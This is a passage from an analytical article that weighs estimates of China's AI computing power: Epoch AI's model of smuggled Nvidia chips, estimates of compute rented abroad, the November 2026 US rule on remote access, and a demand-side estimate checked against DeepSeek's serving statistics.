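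In its simulation, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips reached China, and that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers did. It then applies a general discount because some reports may be false or exaggerated, with a central value of 80% for the reports' accuracy.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from known cases by guessing what share journalists and investigators have found. Its central value is about 25%, influenced by studies that put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. One reason to expect a low rate is that BIS has only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist.

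The resulting median for diversion is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, this corresponds to about 130,000 H100e of known smuggling that really reached China, less than half of what the allegations add up to. Holding the 130,000 fixed shows how much depends on the rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
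| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

These totals cover most of Epoch AI's interval, so the guessed detection rate affects the estimate more than any detail of the cases. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for that rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate.

### Resale, and the combined estimate

To estimate resale, Epoch AI used CNAS's range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It also kept CNAS's range for sales per seller, but allowed for a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year between April and July 2025. During those months, the United States had banned the H20, and one reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips.

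Epoch AI changed how the estimate models variation in sales between sellers. It varied each seller's sales individually and added a shared factor that moves all sellers up or down together. This is a compromise between drawing one average for the whole market, which makes the range too wide because every seller is then large or small at once, and drawing each seller's sales independently, which makes it too narrow because the differences cancel out. Epoch AI then assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled the result up to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

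The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the other estimate's median of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate's 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments include specific quantities. The combined median is this high because Epoch AI averaged the random draws of the two simulations, and both distributions have a long upper tail.

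As a simplified example, suppose that each method gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1.3 million with equal probability. Five of the nine equally likely pairs of draws include at least one 1.3 million, and each of those pairs averages 800,000 or more. The median of the averages is therefore 800,000, although the median of each method is 500,000. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, because the average reaches 1.3 million only when both draws are 1.3 million.

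This procedure makes sense if diversion and resale are independent measurements whose errors partly cancel. If they are competing models and only one is right, it is better to pick one at random in each run. The combined median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000, and the upper end of the interval between 1.6 and 2.3 million. The 660,000 figure is within that range for the median, so the choice affects the width of the interval more than the central figure.

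### Why Epoch AI's total is higher

Epoch AI compared its results with the earlier estimates, in both chips and H100e. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals, in thousands.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17 to 772) | 103,000 (13 to 599) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66 to 440) | 159,000 (64 to 419) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123 to 388) | 312,000 (176 to 565) |
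| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110 to 751) | 480,000 (189 to 1,289) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191 to 1,012) | 452,000 (194 to 1,300) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211 to 1,086) | 663,000 (294 to 1,593) |

Over both years, Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model. For 2025, the difference depends mainly on the share of Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that about 30% were Blackwells. Epoch AI's average 1.71, which implies that nearly half were.

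Epoch AI has good reasons for the higher share. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on the black market, the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025, and most of the chips missing from Megaspeed seem to be Blackwells. But the difference in chip mix explains only about two fifths of the gap for 2025, and the rest comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count.

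Replacing Zakaria's 452,000 with 660,000 would raise his in-country total from 1.82 to 2.03 million H100e and his headline figure from 2.85 to 3.05 million. Across Epoch AI's interval, the headline figure would range from 2.7 to 4.0 million. At the top of that interval, China would have obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own chipmakers combined.

### How independent are the estimates?

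Each central estimate falls well inside the others' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk copied its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled its 2025 simulation on CNAS's. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's numbers for sellers and sales. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations, and both 2026 estimates rely heavily on the Supermicro indictment. Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist also commented on Epoch AI's work before publication.

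Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent of the set because it starts from indictments and import figures instead of a count of sellers. It still overlaps with the resale evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and Supermicro servers were popular with the resellers whom the *Financial Times* investigated. If CNAS badly misjudged the average seller's sales, only the diversion estimate would be unaffected, but its central value depends on a detection rate taken from studies of tax evasion and fraud.

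### Evidence from later in 2026

C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, searched public records for restricted Nvidia chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 also showed 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained around 440 chips.

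C4ADS therefore documented about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. This count is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because Kondi included only chips named explicitly in the records, and smugglers often relabel their goods, sometimes as tea or toys. The report is better evidence that the trade continued and that some buyers had ties to China's defence industry. It is not fully independent of the press coverage, since C4ADS had supplied procurement and trade data to a *New York Times* investigation of the same trade.

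Court cases have added larger quantities. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, those servers held about 1,000 chips, or 2,500 H100e. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accuse him of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers. If those servers had the same price and mix of chips as Supermicro's, they held about 17,000 H100e.

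Singapore prosecutors brought 41 charges against a company director in November over purchases of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Those servers could add another 7,300 chips, but Epoch AI may already have counted some of them, because its list has an entry for Li Ming, a defendant in the same affair. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that preliminary investigations traced servers only as far as Malaysia.

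Even if all of these chips reached China and none were in the earlier list, they would raise the total from known allegations, 282,000 H100e, by only about a tenth. Some may also have moved in 2026, after the period the estimates cover.

In the Supermicro case, one of the two largest, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

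Megaspeed's share of the smuggled chips is still unresolved. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department confirmed in November that it was leading a criminal investigation, and that American officials said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. No charges against either company had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported its imports, and that the firm at the centre of the affair had announced an inventory audit.

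If an audit found all 50,000 missing chips in Southeast Asia, the number of chips in the known smuggling allegations would fall by two fifths. Any of those chips that Chinese companies were renting would then count as remote access instead of smuggling.

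## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Remote access to chips abroad is the largest part of Zakaria's count, at 1,026,000 H100e with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It is also the part he trusts least, because only the cloud companies know who their customers are. He asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

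### Why firms could rent what they could not buy

American export controls mainly govern the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge across borders. A company that rents a chip sends it data and gets results back over the internet, while the chip stays where it is. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

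BIS treated sales of the same chips differently. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore could not buy Nvidia's B200s without a licence, but an American cloud company could buy them, install them in Malaysia and rent them all to ByteDance.

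Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. BIS had little power to stop this, since a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan found solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, but little evidence that they do so in the United States. He thinks they probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

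### Zakaria's simulation

Zakaria first estimated the compute at each known site or group of sites, then allowed for what nobody had found. In outline:

rented compute = (clusters in Southeast Asia + data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia) × multiplier for undiscovered access

Zakaria used a range for each input. For Southeast Asia, he used separate ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba and for a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. He gave INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, a narrower range because its number of chips was known. For the other regions, he relied on tender documents and scattered reports. He published the code and a table of inputs with the article.

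Two reported deals show how much the largest clusters matter. Tan reports that INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals provide about 43,000 H100e, only 4% of Zakaria's median. Knowing exactly how many chips INF Tech used would therefore barely narrow the estimate of the total.

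Zakaria considers the Johor cluster the biggest variable. SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and the two companies' largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia, presumably the one in Johor, was on course to hold perhaps the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. That is about 600,000 H100e, more than half of Zakaria's median. But the rest of his count is for the end of 2025, when a cluster still under construction would add much less than at its planned size.

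Unlike the other inputs, the multiplier scales everything it applies to. If it were 1.5, an extra 100,000 H100e at a known site would add 150,000 to the total. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 would increase the total by a third, whatever the size of the known sites. Evidence about Johor can improve the estimate for Johor, but it is little help in estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent from providers that no journalist has investigated.

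Zakaria is most worried about neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for access, but does not know how many neoclouds agreed. He says the answer could change his estimate greatly. His interval looks too narrow for the number he calls the most uncertain of all, because the top is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for his smuggling total.

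American customers could presumably use some of the chips in the total, as Zakaria acknowledges, so not all of this compute is reserved for China. The line between rented and smuggled compute is also unclear. Megaspeed, which is under investigation for diverting chips, also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the 86,000 chips Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites are as powerful on average as the 50,000 missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e. Zakaria's article does not mention Megaspeed.

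### King's upper and lower bounds

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, took a simpler approach in May. Instead of simulating a central value, she looked for the most that Chinese companies could be renting and the least that they were known to rent. The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold and removes those that are not available to rent:

| Step | H100e remaining |
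|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort out Nvidia's remaining customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

For the third step, King included data centres that opened as late as May 2026. She assumed that operators need three to six months to test new chips, so these sites would contain chips sold by the end of 2025.

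The result is a ceiling on rentable capacity, which Chinese companies would reach only by renting all of it and leaving none for other customers. Zakaria's median is 11% of the 9 million, and the top of his interval is 20%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the large cloud companies rent out only part of their compute, so the true ceiling may be lower.

King's lower bound is 670,000 H100e, based on press investigations and other public reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. She thinks the true figure is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate, because 9 million is far more than journalists have found.

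That conclusion holds only if journalists have found most of the rentals or if overstatements in their reports roughly cancel out what they missed. Both are possible. Renting was legal, so companies had less reason to hide it than smugglers did, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to conceal. Some of the reported deals may also be for capacity that did not exist yet. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" compute in Malaysia. But smaller contracts with neoclouds could easily escape notice.

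The total depends heavily on the assumed discovery rate. If the 670,000 figure is accurate and covers two thirds of all rentals, the total is about 1 million, close to Zakaria's estimate. If it covers only a quarter, the share that Epoch AI assumed for smuggling, the total is 2.7 million, well above his interval.

King considers ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e similar to her own, but the two estimates may rely on many of the same reports. King and ChinaTalk also differ on how much compute China has at home. King says that rentals could increase China's compute by over 60%, or by at least 80% using ChinaTalk's rental estimate, which implies that China has about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e of its own. Zakaria counts 1.82 million, which would make the increase 37% with King's rental estimate and 56% with ChinaTalk's.

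### Could Chinese companies train models abroad?

Zakaria adds that latency, the delay before data sent from one place arrives in another, probably prevents Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. Latency between the chips in a training run matters a great deal because each chip does part of the calculation and they must repeatedly combine their results. Developers therefore put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

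The distance between the chips and the engineers matters far less. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Johor, Malaysia, is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a message and its reply take at least 45 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for a training run that lasts weeks. The developer can copy the training data to Malaysia beforehand and download the finished model afterwards.

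Latency would make it very hard to use all 1,026,000 H100e for a single run, because the chips are in many places. If this is what Zakaria meant, the same limit applies to the chips inside China, which are also in many data centres. Latency does not rule out a large run within one cluster, such as Johor.

According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech used its Indonesian chips to train AI for finance and science. Tan also reports an argument that individual renters may not have much compute, because 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That limit comes from INF Tech's budget and would not apply to a company with access to a much larger cluster.

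A reader who replied to Zakaria's article also doubted that latency was a barrier, and thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle to training there. These restrictions would matter most when a company wants to train on its customers' conversations or viewing histories. They should matter less in the early stages of training a language model, which rely largely on public text. They could also make it harder to serve users in China from Malaysia, though not users elsewhere. Data rules therefore affect which jobs Chinese companies send abroad, but they are a poor reason to exclude rented chips from the compute available for training.

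Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, may be the most important example. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

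Kratsios's use of "likely" suggests that he was inferring what Moonshot did with the Thai chips. His accusation also covered both a purchase, which needed a licence, and remote use, which BIS did not yet restrict. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise says the American government's account includes both purchased Blackwell systems and time on foreign clouds.

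Moonshot may also have rented restricted chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents showing a deal for 32 servers with B300 chips there, but Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, or about 640 H100e. It is unclear how much of K3's training took place abroad.

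Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that by early November Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe. The company mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

### From the House bill to the November rule

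Congress tried to close the gap before BIS did. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of controlled chips as an export, so BIS could require licences for cloud services abroad and in the United States. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised bill in January 2026.

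Supporters of controls argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same customer use it over the internet. Tan gives several arguments against controls. The United States can cut off access only once, so acting early would use up leverage it may need later. China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare earths. American intelligence agencies may also be able to learn about Chinese AI projects from cloud providers. Finally, data centres in Southeast Asia could switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, though this risk is limited for now because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export.

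Kimi K3 made the issue more urgent. According to Stanciuc, a few days after Kratsios's accusation, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely and those where smugglers operated. She adds that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud services, since the agency had built its powers around the movement of physical goods.

The interim final rule that BIS released in mid-November avoids part of this problem by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate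 parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be more than seven times the threshold. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between connected sites, because the rule counts the combined computing power of data centres that share resources as one system. To provide all of Zakaria's 1,026,000 H100e without exceeding the threshold, they would need about 1,350 separate data centres.

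A second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption from this requirement for companies headquartered in the United States, if the exporter files monthly reports. Oracle could therefore ship chips to Johor for other customers without a licence, but would still need one to supply a large cluster for ByteDance.

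Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is more serious for a cloud company that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips than for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This may matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose video apps use AI to choose clips for each viewer. The more of its rented compute ByteDance uses for recommendations, the less the rule will reduce ChinaTalk's count.

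The rule may also fail to cover data centres inside the United States. Stan describes the first requirement as applying to data centres anywhere, but the rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Tan says a sale to a company operating in the United States is none of these. He expected that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones, so he favours restricting both together.

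Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major consequences for a wide range of industries and advises cloud companies to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also warns that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. John Moolenaar was more positive, calling the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because BIS normally writes its own rules.

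### Identifying the customers

Enforcing the threshold requires cloud providers to know who is renting their chips. Zakaria wants the government to mandate this through a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to the checks banks make on account holders. The Biden administration proposed one for cloud companies in January 2024, but it never took effect. Zakaria argues that a scheme would be useful even if the government blocked no rentals, since it would show how much compute Chinese companies use.

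BIS has adopted parts of the idea. Its January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries to identify their end users.

Tan warns that a customer's name may reveal little, because a Chinese company can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network, or divide a training run between several providers. BIS already struggles to check physical shipments, so cloud companies would have to do most of the work. Tan suggests focusing on companies already under American restrictions and auditing any customer that uses more than a set amount of compute.

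Licence applications could provide much better figures than Zakaria's simulation, if data centres apply and BIS publishes the totals. When it announced the rule, BIS did not say how much compute restricted users were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### The count if access shrinks

Adding different amounts of rented compute to Zakaria's 1.82 million H100e in China gives the following totals:

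| Rented compute | H100e rented | China's total, H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Zakaria's interval | 1,800,000 | 3,619,000 | 50% |
| Zakaria's median | 1,026,000 | 2,845,000 | 36% |
| King's lower bound | 670,000 | 2,489,000 | 27% |
| Half of Zakaria's median | 513,000 | 2,332,000 | 22% |
| None | 0 | 1,819,000 | 0% |

Losing all remote access would reduce ChinaTalk's headline figure by more than a third. The practical loss could be greater because many of the rented chips are Blackwells, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy. The loss could also exceed 1,026,000 H100e if clusters in Johor and elsewhere grew during 2026.

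Moonshot responded to the rule within days by abandoning a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, about $80,000 per chip, the deal would have covered some 1,900 chips, or 4,700 H100e. That is less than half a percent of Zakaria's estimate for remote access. Because the deal had not gone ahead, its cancellation reduces future growth more than existing use.

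The larger test will come in February, when the 90 days run out. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years, so operators have a strong incentive to seek licences or exemptions. Operators that lose those customers will still have the chips, and renting them to companies from other countries would lower China's total. If the chips were smuggled into China instead, they would only move from one part of ChinaTalk's count to another.

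## How was the estimate from demand built?

Corvino listed the work that Chinese AI systems do, estimated how much compute each kind of work takes, and allowed for idle chips. This method does not distinguish between chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented. His article for ChinaTalk describes it as less precise than counting chips, with "much more vibes-based guessing".

| Quantity | Calculation | H100e |
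|---|---|---|
| Inference, as chips working non-stop | Sum of all workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 0.55 | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All chips acquired | 558,000 ÷ 0.20 | 2,800,000 |

The 237,000 figure is an average over the day. A service that uses 20 chips for twelve hours a day and none for the rest averages ten, but its owner still needs all 20. Corvino therefore divides by inference utilisation, the share of deployed inference chips in use at a given moment. Chips sit idle at night, when traffic is low, and operators keep some spare for sudden peaks. Corvino considers 40% to 70% plausible and uses the midpoint, 55%. The total would be 3.6 million at 40% and 2.3 million at 70%, but he doesn't include this uncertainty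 in his published range.

The division by 20% covers chips in transit, in reserve or not yet fully online, although the steps before it have already allowed for some idle time. Together the two divisions multiply every inference estimate by about nine:

1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.20) = 9.1

A guess that is wrong by 10,000 H100e therefore changes the headline figure by 91,000. Multiplying out each entry gives its contribution to the 2.8 million:

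| Workload | H100e before scaling up | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 50,000 | 455,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | 45,000 | 409,000 |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 273,000 |
| Casual users | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| All other inference | 111,000 | 1,009,000 |
| Training | 128,000 | 638,000 |
| Total | 365,000 | 2,793,000 |

The other inference covers regular chatbot users (Corvino estimates 175 to 240 million), foreign users of Chinese services such as DeepSeek, video generators such as Kling and Seedance, and scientific work. One reader was surprised that Corvino gave science a third more compute than domestic video production.

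### Business customers

Corvino found little Chinese data on how much businesses use AI, so he started from OpenAI. In a 2025 report, OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Corvino assumed that each organisation used only the minimum for its group:

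200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens a year

This is 33 billion tokens an hour. At his conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour (the work of one H100e for one hour), serving OpenAI's business customers takes at least 41,000 H100e.

Corvino then added Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and the companies' internal use, sizing each by "a vibe" of how well its business was doing compared with OpenAI's. He set Chinese demand at 40% of the American total because Chinese firms have built AI less deeply into their software and use fewer tokens each. His Chinese figure is 50,000 H100e, which implies an American total of 125,000. OpenAI's disclosures support only a third of that total. The rest is his judgment, as is the 40%. He would accept a Chinese figure anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000, which would put the headline figure between 2.5 and 3.0 million.

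### Recommendation, surveillance and casual use

Apps such as Douyin, Taobao, Kuaishou and Pinduoduo use recommendation systems to rank videos or products for their users. Corvino allocates 30,000 H100e to these systems, but he notes that much of this work runs on specialised chips or on small processors outside data centres. His 55% utilisation figure also fits them poorly, because one of his main reasons for it is the overnight lull in demand, which he says recommendation systems hardly have. At higher utilisation, they would need fewer chips.

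Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras. Processors near the cameras can handle the first detection of a person, but matching the same person across many cameras may require data-centre chips. If all 45,000 H100e were used only for this matching, each would serve about 14,000 cameras. There is almost no public information about military use, so he had nothing comparable to work from. Doubling the 45,000 figure would raise the total to 3.2 million.

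Casual users barely affect the result. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, including people who had tried a feature once. Corvino assumes that about 300 million people send a few short queries a day, totaling around 1,000 tokens per person, and that serving them takes about 1,000 H100e. But processing 300 billion tokens a day on 1,000 H100e would require 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 16 times the rate he used for businesses. At the business rate, casual users would need 15,600 H100e.

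A difference in that direction is reasonable, since providers can answer short questions with small models. But it affects Corvino's comparison of the two groups. He writes that one business using a trillion tokens a year needs more compute than tens of millions of casual users, though it uses only as many tokens as 2.7 million of them.

### The training budget

For training, Corvino estimated a year's work in chip-hours and converted it into a number of chips. He started with DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose developer reported a training run of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each of which counts as one H100e. He raised the reported figure by half, to 4.2 million, because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. They have a motive to do so, since a low figure makes them look efficient and makes tighter export controls look less necessary, but he offers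 no direct evidence that DeepSeek understated its figure.

Corvino then multiplied this across groups of developers. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent each train several leading language models a year and use extra compute for failed runs, tests of individual design choices, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to people's ratings of its answers. The next groups are ten mid-sized laboratories and five state or military organisations. He also included video and image models, simulations for self-driving cars, and about 50 million H100e-hours of research that produces no finished model.

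The total of 298 million H100e-hours is equivalent to 71 DeepSeek-V3 runs at the raised figure. To convert it, Corvino assumed that training clusters run for four months a year, at 80% utilisation during those months:

4 × 730 hours × 0.80 = 2,336 hours per chip

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

A pool of that size could repeat the reported DeepSeek-V3 run in a little over a day. The four-month assumption affects the estimate more than the 50% increase for suspected understatement. Removing that increase would lower the pool by at most a third, to about 85,000 H100e. If clusters trained all year instead of four months, at the same utilisation, 43,000 H100e would be enough, and the headline figure would fall from 2.8 million to 2.4 million.

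There is also good reason to think the training budget is too low. DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, and a model released in 2026 may take much more compute to train. Corvino's allowance for several runs per laboratory covers part of that growth, but he does not separately estimate the compute of any newer model.

### The objection from 140 trillion tokens

On 24 March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, told a press conference that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, according to 人民日报 (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper. A reader asked in a comment on ChinaTalk how Corvino's estimate could fit with that. At the article's own conversion rate:

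140 trillion ÷ 24 ÷ 0.8 million = 7.3 million H100e

These chips would have to work non-stop, so they should be compared with Corvino's 237,000, and there are 31 times as many of them. Their number is also far above the 4.8 million H100e at the top of Zakaria's interval for all the chips China can use. At least one of three numbers must be badly wrong: the official token count, Corvino's inference total, or the 0.8 million.

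DeepSeek has published the figures needed to test the conversion rate. At the end of a week of software releases, which the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) covered on 1 March 2025, the company described how it serves its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek's *Day 6* gives statistics for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February. Its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. They occupied 226.75 servers on average, each with eight H800s:

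226.75 × 8 × 24 = 43,536 GPU-hours

Dividing the company's stated cost of $87,072 by its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour gives the same number. The tokens per hour then depend on which tokens one counts:

| Tokens counted | Tokens in 24 hours | Tokens per GPU-hour | H100e needed for 140 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 776 billion | 17.8 million | 327,000 |
| Without cached input | 434 billion | 10.0 million | 585,000 |
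| Output only | 168 billion | 3.9 million | 1,510,000 |

Cached input is text that the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. DeepSeek stores the intermediate results on disk and reloads them, which takes far less computing time than calculating them again. More than half of its input came from this cache. New input also takes less computing time per token than output, because a model can process many input tokens at once but writes its answer one token at a time.

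Even counting only output tokens, each of DeepSeek's chips handled almost five times as many tokens as Corvino assumed. Counting input tokens as well, each chip handled 22 times as many. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes the official count as a measure of all model processing, so the rate that includes input is probably the right one.

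The resulting 327,000 H100e is 38% more than Corvino's 237,000, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. DeepSeek counted all chips assigned to serving users, even when they were lightly used. Corvino's closest equivalent is the 431,000 chips he estimates are deployed for inference, or about 295,000 after removing recommendation, surveillance, military and industrial work. DeepSeek's rate gives a total about a tenth higher than that, a negligible difference in a calculation like this. With that rate, the estimate from demand no longer conflicts with the March count.

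### How typical is DeepSeek's rate?

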